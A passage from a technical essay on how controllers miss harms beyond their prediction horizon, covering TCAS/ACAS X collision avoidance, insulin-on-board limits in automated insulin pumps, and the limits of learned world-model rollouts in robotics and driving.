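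In slow encounters, modified tau can be a very poor estimate of the earliest time an intruder could arrive. Two aircraft 0.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 10 knots are inside DMOD, so modified tau is zero, but an intruder accelerating at a third of g would still need more than 20 seconds to arrive. Kuchar reports errors of this size and shows their possible consequences in a simulated encounter. TCAS told the pilot to descend while the intruder was also descending, and the aircraft nearly collided. With an exact formula for the earliest time, TCAS told the pilot to climb through the intruder's altitude instead, and the aircraft passed safely.

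Lincoln Laboratory tested the exact formula and a simpler alternative in large simulations, with 200,000 encounters for each combination of formula, equipment and altitude band. In the highest band, where the simulation included many slow encounters, the exact formula greatly reduced the risk from intruders without TCAS. When the intruder had TCAS but its pilot ignored it, TCAS increased the risk in that band, whichever formula it used. But both alternatives did slightly worse than the existing formula when averaged over all altitudes. Kuchar concluded that fixing the problem properly would require wider changes to the logic and perhaps several years of work. The group preparing the next update recommended not delaying the update for that work.

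It is uncertain how often the flaw matters. The simulation probably contained too many nearly parallel flights at high altitude, and nobody had identified a case in actual operations. Kuchar still warned that TCAS could cause a collision in this way, but did not estimate how likely this was.

### ACAS X

The FAA has since developed a successor, ACAS X. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that prediction is hard because the sensors are noisy and both pilots and aircraft vary in how they behave. ACAS X therefore replaces the straight-line prediction with probabilities for the ways each aircraft may climb, descend or turn.

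Engineers use dynamic programming to compute the advice before the system flies. They give a near collision a large negative score and each instruction a small negative one, because instructions disrupt the flight. The computation then works backwards in time. An action's score in a given state is its immediate score plus the probability-weighted average of the best scores available in the states that may follow. Engineers store these scores in a large table. In flight, the system interpolates between the entries nearest its current state, corrects for factors such as proximity to the ground, and generally picks the action with the highest score. Like TCAS, it does not learn while flying.

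In principle the scores cover all future paths, with no equivalent of the 25-second threshold, but the sizes of the tables suggest a practical limit of about 40 seconds. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes two tables that the system consults in turn. The first covers the horizontal geometry. The second has 38,053,125 entries, exactly 41 times the number of combinations of relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the state of the previous instruction. The factor of 41 would fit a countdown to horizontal conflict from 40 seconds to zero in one-second steps.

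The first table distinguishes slow closure from fast by storing range and relative speed separately, whereas tau merges them into one number. Its entries are 50 ft apart at short range and 10 ft per second (6 knots) apart at low speeds, down to zero. Two aircraft 420 ft apart and closing at 10 knots have different entries from two that are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, so the scores can reflect that a single turn could put the first pair on a collision course. Protecting slowly closing aircraft still conflicts with avoiding needless alerts, and the designers have added a special mode, ACAS Xo, for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches.

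### What formal verification found

Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X team to check the advice by mathematical proof. For each instruction they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction can't have a near collision. They assumed that the intruder flies straight and that the pilot responds within a set delay, and they verified the regions with theorem-proving software. They compared the regions with all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values for which the tables together give a score.

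With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7% of these points either had safe advice or had no safe instruction available. In the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the test, but another instruction would have passed. Many of these points are harmless because the test treats every instruction as final, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later.

A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allowed for one later correction. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on assumptions about the pilot. These failures are more serious because the first instruction may lead to an irrecoverable state when a better instruction was available.

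In one slow encounter, the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing at 90 ft per second (53 knots). Both are descending, with the intruder 300 ft higher and coming down faster. The table's advice is to keep descending. By the time the pilot can respond to a second instruction, even the steepest available descent is too slow to stay below the intruder, and the low closing speed keeps the aircraft within 500 ft of each other horizontally for seven seconds. An immediate instruction to climb would have prevented the near collision.

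The 2015 comparison includes a case where the aircraft approach each other even more slowly. The intruder is 1,000 ft above and 150 ft away horizontally, descending at 3,000 ft per minute, with a relative horizontal speed of 12 knots. The table gives no instruction. If the pilot happens to climb during the next second, even ordering the strongest descent afterwards can't prevent a near collision about half a minute later.

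In a third example, an instruction not to climb put the aircraft on a collision course, although its original path would have avoided a collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of the horizontal timing. The designers were already correcting this fault, which resembles the one in TCAS. All these results come from version 13 of the tables, so they show what kinds of error to look for but don't establish how safe the current version is. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and left out the in-flight corrections.

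Assuming that the intruder flies straight is a serious limitation when aircraft approach each other slowly, because the danger is a turn. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, under certain conditions, one pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the other does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. They proved that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the ACAS X table would recommend it.

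### Present status

Airliners still fly with TCAS II. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020, and in 2024 Suchy's tutorial gave about 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows airliners to carry ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS II, instead of the latest TCAS software. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that no such systems are in use yet. A manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN to expect them between 2035 and 2040, because US rules will require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft designs.

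Congress could bring that date forward. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, US accident investigators recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that congressional leaders announced an agreement in principle on a safety bill on 17 November 2026. The bill's central requirement is a different technology, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

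## Insulin pumps whose doses act for hours

A dose of insulin lowers blood sugar over several hours, and the pump can't take it back. A controller that predicts less than an hour ahead therefore predicts only the early part of each dose's effect. Engineers usually address this by keeping a running estimate of the insulin that has yet to act and limiting new doses accordingly, rather than by extending the forecast to several hours.

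People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. They generally try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. High glucose does most of its damage over years, but low glucose (hypoglycemia) can quickly cause confusion, seizures or coma.

### How the controller picks a dose

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor, a program that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them under the skin. The pump supplies a steady background rate of insulin, and the program adjusts that rate, usually every five minutes. Many systems use model predictive control. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes one based on years of work by Dassau, Doyle and others. It aims to keep glucose within a zone rather than at a single value, and the standard version's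 daytime zone is 90–120 mg/dL.

The controller searches for the best sequence of five doses, covering 25 minutes (the control horizon), and assumes the pump will return to the background rate afterwards. A simple linear model predicts glucose for nine steps, or 45 minutes (the prediction horizon). The controller penalizes a plan more the further predicted glucose strays from the zone, and adds a penalty for fast rises. It penalizes doses above the background rate 65 times as heavily as doses the same amount below it, because too much insulin is the more urgent danger. The controller replans after each dose.

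Other horizons are similar. Tandem's Control-IQ, a system on the market, predicts 30 minutes ahead, according to *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

These horizons are short compared with how long insulin acts. Rapid-acting types start working within 30–60 minutes and peak within two hours, according to *Comparative pharmacodynamic and pharmacokinetic characteristics of subcutaneous insulin glulisine and insulin aspart*. They usually last three to five hours, as Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022) note in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*.

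*Velocity-weighting model predictive control of an artificial pancreas* (Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle, 2020), a patent for a related controller, gives the full equations of a prediction model. Applied to a single insulin dose, the equations predict that glucose will reach its lowest point nearly six hours later. Only about 7% of that drop occurs by the end of the 45-minute forecast.

### Three doses that add up to a low

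When a new dose of insulin starts acting before earlier doses have finished, their effects overlap. Doctors call this insulin stacking, and *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes it as a common contributor to low blood sugar after people correct a high reading.

Suppose insulin acts evenly over four hours, so a quarter of each dose acts in each hour. Some insulin pumps use this straight-line rule. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* explains that with the duration set to four hours, 10 units delivered two hours ago count as 5 units still active. Suppose also that each unit eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the background insulin keeps glucose steady, and the person doesn't eat or exercise.

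Once an hour, a simple controller predicts glucose one hour ahead. It gives 2 units of insulin if it predicts a level of at least 180 mg/dL even with the new dose. Its predictions are perfect and fully account for earlier doses.

| Time (hours) | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin still active before the dose (units) | New dose (units) | Predicted glucose one hour later (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 2 | 280 |
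| 1 | 280 | 1.5 | 2 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 2.5 | 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 180 | 3.0 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each dose looks reasonable because glucose is still at or above the top of the healthy range an hour later. The controller stops dosing at three hours, but 3 units of insulin are still active, enough to lower glucose by another 120 mg/dL. Glucose drops below 70 mg/dL after five and a half hours, three and a half hours after the last dose. To predict this drop before giving that dose, the controller would have to look more than 42 five-minute steps ahead, while the zone controller looks nine steps ahead.

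Replanning can help because a pump can suspend the background insulin. If the background rate were 0.75 units an hour and the pump stopped it as soon as the forecast fell below 70, glucose would bottom out at about 68 instead of 60. Stopping earlier would help more. But the pump can withhold only insulin it hasn't yet delivered, and withholding insulin takes as long to affect glucose as a dose does. If that isn't enough, the person has to eat something sugary.

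### The insulin-on-board limit

Insulin on board is an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. The program calculates it from the record of past doses and a decay curve, such as the straight line in the example. Ozaslan and colleagues use it to cap each new dose:

largest dose above the background rate = (current glucose − reference glucose) / correction factor − insulin on board

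The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The first term is the insulin needed to bring glucose down to the reference level, and the second is the insulin already in the body. If the result is negative, the cap is zero and the pump can deliver no more than the background rate. The cap never forces delivery below that rate, although the controller may still go lower.

With a reference level of 110 mg/dL, the cap leaves the first two doses in the example unchanged. Before the third, the person needs (240 − 110)/40 = 3.25 units and has 2.5 units from the earlier doses still to act, so the cap reduces the third dose from 2 units to 0.75. The three doses then total 4.75 units and lower glucose by 190 mg/dL, to 110.

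The cap works because it limits the level at which glucose will settle:

settling level = current glucose − correction factor × insulin on board

Just before the third dose, the settling level is 240 − 40 × 2.5 = 140 mg/dL. A 2-unit dose immediately lowers it to 60, although measured glucose will stay above 70 for another three and a half hours. As the insulin acts, glucose and insulin on board fall together and the settling level stays the same. By calculating the settling level when it chooses a dose, the controller can therefore detect a harm that lies hours beyond its horizon. *A Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas Using Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Buckingham and colleagues, 2009) gives this as the purpose of such constraints, which "explicitly include the future effect" of insulin the pump has already delivered.

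In real systems, the decay curve can depend on the glucose level. Gondhalekar and colleagues assume that insulin from the controller lasts two hours when glucose is above 300 mg/dL, but eight hours when it is at or below 140. A longer assumed duration raises the estimate of insulin on board, so the controller doses more cautiously as glucose falls toward normal. The controller in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) also includes insulin on board in its dose constraints and allows less insulin at lower glucose levels.

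### Why not look further ahead?

A four-hour forecast would also catch the low in the example, but the example has no meals or exercise and its model is perfect. Gondhalekar and colleagues write that long horizons "do not yield useful predictions" because the model differs so much from a real patient. Their 45-minute horizon is much shorter than the rise in glucose after a large meal, which can last up to eight hours if the person doesn't tell the system about the meal.

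Studies of glucose forecasting mostly stop at an hour. Yang, Abudukeremu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 270 studies in *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, but their breakdown by horizon has only three results beyond an hour. Comparing horizons within the same reports, they estimated that the typical error grows by 8.67 mg/dL for each extra 30 minutes. At that rate, the error at four hours would be about 60 mg/dL larger than at half an hour, which is more than the difference between a normal 110 and a low of 70. The estimate comes from only eight reports, some of which share data, and after allowing for the overlap, Yang and colleagues could not rule out zero growth. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the difficulty of predicting beyond six hours to meals, stress and physical activity that the models leave out.

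Some designers also try to forecast meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes controllers that anticipate meals from a person's past eating habits, and others that predict how uncertain future glucose is.

The insulin-on-board limit also relies on a very simple long-range prediction, that all the active insulin will work as expected and nothing else will change glucose. If the person eats, the limit may hold back insulin they need, and glucose stays high for longer. That is the less dangerous error, and the limit grows again as glucose rises. The minimum distance in TCAS similarly replaces a long forecast with a cautious assumption about what could happen.

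Exercise is harder to allow for, because it can change how fast the body absorbs insulin. A snack before or during exercise can also raise glucose and prompt the system to correct it by giving more insulin. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies, warns that these corrections can add a lot of active insulin during exercise and start a cycle of glucose lows. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G has an exercise setting that stops automatic corrections, but the user has to turn it on.

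A longer forecast can still help check a dose chosen another way. Before giving an automatic correction, the MiniMed 780G estimates whether the dose would bring glucose below 79 mg/dL in the next two hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. In the example, a two-hour check would have allowed the third dose, because glucose was still 120 mg/dL two hours later.

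### Tests of the limit

The studies below vary the limit but keep the horizon fixed, so they don't show how well a longer horizon would have worked. *Safety constraints in an artificial β-cell* (Ellingsen, 2008) compared a predictive controller with and without the limit, using a simulator with ten virtual adults. The limit cut time in hypoglycemia from 14.4% to 1.5%, with no significant increase in time with high glucose. The best results came from a third controller, which used insulin-on-board calculations to handle meals and did no predictive optimisation. Around meals, tracking active insulin apparently mattered more than optimising over a short forecast.

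A harder test gave a smaller effect. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) simulated nine adults over three days with 12 unannounced meals, running the scenario 30 times for each person. The controller predicts 40 minutes ahead. As safeguards, it subtracts insulin on board from each dose and uses an adaptive weight to change its dose rate more gradually when glucose is falling.

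| Safeguards | Time at or below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| Insulin on board | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive weight | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Both | 5.8% | 8.2% |

The insulin-on-board safeguard alone produced no statistically significant improvement. But time at or below 70 mg/dL fell for all nine virtual adults, and the tests seem to have compared group averages rather than each person's results with and without the safeguard, which makes a consistent change harder to detect. The more serious problem is that, even with the safeguard, the virtual adults spent 13.3% of the day, more than three hours, at or below 70. Liu and colleagues used a three-hour duration of insulin action for everyone, and they point out that an incorrect duration can itself cause low blood sugar.

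Insulin absorption varies by 10–30% within one person, according to Villa-Tamayo and colleagues. If the program assumes too short a duration, it underestimates the insulin on board and allows too large a dose. In the example, assuming two hours instead of four would lower that estimate before the third dose from 2.5 units to 1. The cap would rise to 2.25 units, and the program would allow the full dose.

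Villa-Tamayo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for insulin on board by letting the speed of insulin action vary by 30% either way. They set the limit within that range according to the current glucose, its trend and how far the patient has recently departed from the model. In simulated adults whose response to insulin varied through the day, time in hypoglycemia was 2.1% with the basic predictive controller, 1.5% with an earlier adaptive limit and zero with the new limit. Time in the healthy range rose from 83.8% with the basic controller to 92.7% with the new limit, so the extra safety didn't come from giving less insulin all the time.

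A recent study of real patients seems to contradict the warning about short durations. Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, followed 91 children and young adults who switched to an "active insulin time" of two hours and a glucose target of 100 mg/dL. Most already had that target, so the main change for them was a shorter active insulin time, usually down from three hours. After three months, time in the healthy range rose from 71.9% to 75.0%. Time between 54 and 69 mg/dL was almost unchanged (1.63% before and 1.71% after), and nobody had a severe low. Automatic corrections rose from 0.14 to 0.18 units per kilogram of body weight per day.

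The setting is well below the three to five hours for which insulin usually acts, so it serves more to adjust how aggressively the pump corrects than to reflect how long insulin acts in the patient. The pump also has other safeguards, including the two-hour check, and its main algorithm isn't model predictive control. The study had no control group. It excluded people with a recent severe low or more than 10% of their time below range, and it included only patients who kept the new settings throughout, so it would have missed anyone who switched back because of lows. The results support a shorter setting for low-risk users of this pump, but not for a controller that relies mainly on the insulin-on-board limit to prevent stacking.

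If the dose limit is too strict, glucose can stay high after the system reaches it. Users then often give themselves extra insulin, which can cause low glucose if they overcorrect, according to *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*. The estimate of active insulin may also be incomplete. The MiniMed 780G's displayed figure leaves out all background insulin, including the pump's automatic increases, according to the position statement on exercise.

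### Learned controllers

Researchers have also trained neural networks to choose insulin doses. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains a network to replace a predictive controller on small, low-power devices. When a network copies such a controller's doses, its choices still depend on how far ahead the controller plans, even though the network itself makes no forecast.

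Other systems keep the limit outside the learned part. In *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, a network calculates the larger single doses while a separate safety layer estimates insulin on board. As the estimate nears a fixed ceiling, the layer changes the glucose target so that the pump suspends delivery. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the whole delay between a dose and low blood sugar. The ceiling has to leave a margin because suspending the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body.

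A simpler rule requires a gap between doses. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated patients must wait at least 60 minutes between doses, and the simulator also applies safety checks based on the glucose sensor. The gap prevents rapid stacking, but insulin acts for much longer than an hour. The waiting rule alone would have allowed all three doses in the example, which are exactly an hour apart.

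## Longer rollouts and how far learned models can see

Engineers keep insulin controllers' forecasts short because the patient models behind them are poor. If a learned world model can predict further ahead, the simplest way to deal with a harm beyond the horizon, H, is to raise H. This works only if the longer rollout reaches the harm and the model still predicts it correctly at that point. Most experiments on longer rollouts involve robots trying to reach distant goals. Results are less encouraging in the few experiments where researchers check the rollouts for hazards.

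### Reaching a distant target

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* uses 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. A vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a learned predictor forecasts how the robot's actions will change those numbers. The planner imagines five steps ahead and picks the plan whose imagined states come closest to an image of the target.

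The study tests how far away a target can be by comparing an expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives. It counts the planner as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the alternatives score better than the expert's actions. With five-step rollouts, the planner was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the vision network, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On recordings of a real robot arm, the reliable range was zero to five steps.

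Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the planner's range, and neither did replacing it with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. With the simulator, the planner succeeded 92% of the time for targets five steps away but only 41% of the time for targets twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so prediction errors made almost no difference at that distance. The planner failed because it judged plans by how close they came to the target within five steps, and a good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to position the gripper before grasping.

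Longer rollouts did help. When the rollout was long enough to reach the target, the planner ranked the expert's actions reliably at twenty steps, the largest distance in that test. The study then let the planner control the robot:

| Share of tasks completed | 5-step rollouts | 30-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees only the first image | 23% | 36% |
| Planner observes and replans after every step | 30% | 52% |

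The longer rollouts used six times as much computation. With the same computation as the five-step planner, the 30-step planner that replanned still completed 47%. Replanning also helped long rollouts more, adding 16 percentage points compared with 7 for short ones. The best result, 76%, came from five-step rollouts with a series of targets five steps apart, but those targets were taken from an expert's solution to the same task.

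Hazards are harder than goals for a planner that looks only a short way ahead. The robot's score gave it a rough direction towards a target beyond the rollout, but a count of predicted collisions gives no information about hazards beyond the rollout.

### A model that predicts further than its planner looks

The planner in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* moves through a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. With a horizon of five planner steps, it reached 47 of 50 goals that were 25 environment steps away, but only 13 of 50 that were 100 environment steps away. The model could have supported a longer horizon, because its average error was still low after 15 planner steps.

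The study kept the horizon at five and changed the score. The original score measured the distance between the model's internal descriptions of the imagined state and the goal. This distance stopped growing when the real distance reached about 80 units, and it began to shrink beyond about 120, so a plan that moved away from a distant goal could look like progress. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended further from the goal than it had started.

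The new score was a learned estimate of the number of steps between two states. With it, the planner reached 49 of the 50 distant goals. The estimate also reflected the wall, since for the same straight-line distance it was 24% higher when the two points were in different rooms.

A good estimate of what lies beyond the rollout can therefore replace a longer rollout, at least in this world. A cost critic applies the same idea to harm. But the estimate was less useful with a second, less accurate model. It raised success on distant goals from 14% to 34%, while a simpler score based on the agent's position reached 70%. The estimate had been trained on real states, and the second model's imagined states differed too much from them. The study covers only one toy environment, with one training run per model.

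### How much further should a car imagine?

In *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how far ahead a driving planner imagines while keeping its planned path at four seconds. The planner drafts a path from camera images, imagines how the scene would develop if the car followed it, and revises the path. It repeats this several times. The benchmark's score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision.

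| Imagined future | Score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 0.33 s |
| 1 s | 84.7 | 0.50 s |
| 2 s | 87.3 | 0.69 s |
| 3 s | 87.5 | 0.85 s |
| 4 s | 87.9 | 1.07 s |

Almost 90% of the improvement came from the first two seconds of rollout. The last two added 0.6 points and increased computing time by more than half. A car at 15 m/s covers 5 m during the shortest computation and 16 m during the longest. The extra 11 m is more than half the braking car's stopping distance of 18.75 m, so on this hardware a longer rollout could cause a collision that a quicker decision would have avoided.

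The benchmark evaluates a four-second path against recorded traffic that does not react to the car. A harm that takes longer to develop, or that depends on another driver's response, can't affect the score. The small gain after two seconds therefore doesn't show that slow hazards are rare on the road.

### Obstacles that fade during a rollout

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) examined whether a hazard persists in the rollout. They trained a world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. During driving, each new camera image corrects the model's internal state, but a rollout has no new images.

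Kwon and colleagues also trained a probe, a small network that reads the internal state and estimates whether an obstacle is ahead. They applied it to 200 recorded sequences, half of them with an obstacle. The table gives the probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sequence with an obstacle higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

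| Imagined steps since the last camera image | AUC | Gap between average scores with and without an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The probe ranked 15% of pairs wrongly at the start and 29% after 15 steps. Nearly half of the increase in errors came at the first imagined step, so short rollouts are affected too. The simulator ran at 20 frames per second. If each imagined step is one frame, the whole increase happened within three quarters of a second, while the braking car needs to look 2.5 seconds ahead.

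Replanning starts each new rollout from a fresh camera image, but the planner still compares its candidate plans on imagined states. Disagreement among the model's five prediction networks also didn't reveal that the obstacle was disappearing from those states. The networks disagreed about as much with an obstacle ahead as without one, giving an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates and none of nine when it didn't, although it kept to its lane well without them. This is weak evidence that the fading obstacle caused the collisions, because Kwon and colleagues removed six aids at once, including the penalty for approaching an obstacle and some built-in steering manoeuvres.

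The probe's results also need caution because it was trained on states corrected by camera images, so it may read imagined states badly even when they still contain the obstacle. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step, not a continuing decline. But the mismatch may not be fixed, since imagined states may become less like real ones with every step. Kwon and colleagues suggest retraining the probe on imagined states, and they describe the work as a case study of one model from one training run.

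A model may also fail to predict collisions because its training data contain few. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that models trained mostly on routine driving can generate realistic video in which an impending collision ends harmlessly. A longer rollout from such a model would only add more seconds of safe driving after the point where the crash should have happened. In the paper, training on videos of real accidents as well as routine driving, with more weight on the surrounding road users, improved the choice between candidate paths in difficult scenarios. The problem may extend beyond driving. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes that realistic-looking but false predictions concentrate where training data are sparse.

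A model can produce better-looking video and still lose details a driver needs. *Orbis* (2025) presents a driving model that produces long rollouts after training on only 280 hours of video, but acknowledges that the model does not yet generate traffic lights and street signs reliably. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (2025) describes a model that produced sharper pictures after extra training on driving scenes but failed to respond to a pedestrian. That study mostly looks only 2.5 seconds ahead, partly because a single camera can't see much of what will matter later on a city street. A model can allow for the possibility that someone is behind a parked van, but it can't predict the particular pedestrian.

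### A walking robot on a slippery floor

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested whether a model's rollouts respond to a loss of grip. They used a published world model of a simulated two-legged walker and varied the floor's friction coefficient from 1.7 to 0.1. At each setting, the model received five observations and then imagined 64 steps, or about 1.6 seconds.

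Schäfer and colleagues' consistency measure compares each new state with a continuation of the previous one at constant velocity. Slipping should affect this measure because a foot that loses its grip changes the body's motion. In the simulated physics, departures from constant velocity grew as the floor became more slippery, and the robot's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. In the model's rollouts, the measure stayed flat. They conclude that the model continues familiar motions without reproducing the forces behind them.

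The flat measure shows that the rollouts didn't respond to friction, but it doesn't establish why. The model may have lacked the information it needed. Five observations cover less than one stride, so the robot may not have slipped yet, and the model had no other information about the floor. In that case, the remedy would be to observe for longer before planning. The model's imagined motion also departed from constant velocity about 30 times as much as the real motion did, which is odd if the model was just continuing movements. The result covers only the height and vertical speed of one simulated robot.

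In the same experiment, friction made no clear difference to the measure over 16 steps (0.4 seconds), even in the simulated physics, because slipping builds up over several footfalls. A rollout therefore has to last longer than a stride to show this hazard, and at that length the model still failed to predict it.

Training on longer rollouts didn't help either. A policy trained on 64-step rollouts earned a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for one trained on 15-step rollouts, and the model's measure stayed just as flat. Schäfer and colleagues don't claim that the model's insensitivity to friction caused the lower reward, since long rollouts can make training unstable for other reasons.

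### Why a low average error can hide a hazard

These findings conflict only if average error is a good guide to errors about hazards. In the two-room world it may be, because the planner mainly needs the agent's position and there is little else to predict. On a road, the important object can be a tiny part of the scene. The CARLA model receives images of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 4,096 pixels in total. A stopped car that covers 40 of them takes up about 1% of the image, so if the model replaces the car with empty road and gets everything else right, about 99% of its pixels are still correct.

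A learned model can easily miss rare events for the same reason. If one recorded drive in 1,000 ends in a collision, a model that always predicts a safe drive is right 99.9% of the time but misses every collision.

An error that hardly grows along the rollout can be misleading too. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of model over 90 imagined steps. The one that predicts each state only from the state before had relatively low errors at first, but they grew exponentially. The errors of the other three grew much less. The paper suggests that these three may gradually lose information about the particular situation and fall back on general knowledge of how things move. If so, a planner could receive a steady, plausible forecast of an ordinary drive after the model had lost track of an obstacle.

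A better test would use recordings that ended in harm. Engineers could start rollouts at different times before the harm and count how many predict it, then count false alarms on recordings that ended safely. For the braking car, the model would need to predict nearly all collisions 2.5 seconds ahead. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers still have no agreed way to relate the stability of long rollouts to collisions, near misses or leaving the road.

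### Acceptable decisions that add up to harm

In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that even with a good long forecast, a series of decisions can end badly although each one passes its own safety check. A slightly assertive merge may cause no collision, yet force the car behind to brake and set off a chain of braking further back. A car that keeps waiting at a junction avoids conflict each time, but may end up in deadlock or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour.

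They argue that extending the horizon can't solve this by itself. A longer rollout shows more of one imagined future but doesn't preserve what the agent learned from earlier decisions: how others responded, which assumptions failed and whether the agent recovered. They therefore propose a memory of failures, near misses and recoveries that the agent can consult and revise. They still favour longer rollouts in some situations, such as when something blocks the view or the room to recover is shrinking. The paper proposes a research direction and contains no experiments, but a simple calculation can test the argument.

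In the waiting example, a longer horizon may solve the problem. Suppose crossing the junction carries a 5-point risk penalty and each second of travel earns 1 point. A planner that looks four seconds ahead scores crossing at −1 and waiting at 0, so it waits, and it makes the same choice every time it replans. With a ten-second horizon, it scores crossing now at 5 and crossing a second later at 4, so it crosses immediately.

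The merge is harder. Suppose merging forces the car behind to brake at 2 m/s², and each driver further back reacts one second later and brakes 20% harder than the driver in front. Five seconds after the first car brakes, the sixth car is braking at 5 m/s², which is hard but manageable. After eight seconds, the ninth would need 8.6 m/s², roughly the limit of its tyres on a dry road. A nine-second rollout could reveal this danger, which a five-second one would miss.

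But the longer rollout helps only if the model includes all nine cars and predicts how their drivers react. With 25 m between cars, the ninth is more than 200 m back and probably hidden behind the others. If the model replays recorded traffic, the chain of braking will never appear, however long the rollout. The model must also keep track of each car. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) argues that long driving simulations fail because the model has no lasting memory of the road and the individual vehicles, not only because it can take in too few past frames. Ma and colleagues are right that a longer horizon isn't enough here, although the planner mostly needs a better model of the traffic around it.

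Their argument is strongest when harm comes from many separate decisions. If each merge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, a planner that accepts any merge with a risk below 1% will accept every one. Over 1,000 merges, the chance of at least one crash is 63%, but a rollout would have to cover months of driving to show this. Limiting the risk to 1 in 100,000 per merge would keep the total at about 1%, without requiring such a long rollout or any memory of earlier merges.

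A planner needs memory when one decision makes the next more dangerous. On a long descent, each use of the brakes adds heat, and hot brakes grip less. A planner that records only position and speed will miss the brake failure even with a very long rollout. If it also tracks brake temperature, a short rollout may be enough to show that the next stop will take too long. Insulin on board plays the same role for the pump. These running totals are much simpler than the store of past episodes that Ma and colleagues propose. Their store could still help the planner learn how other drivers tend to react, but they warn that changes in sensors or traffic rules can make old experience misleading.

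### The danger of seeking distant rewards

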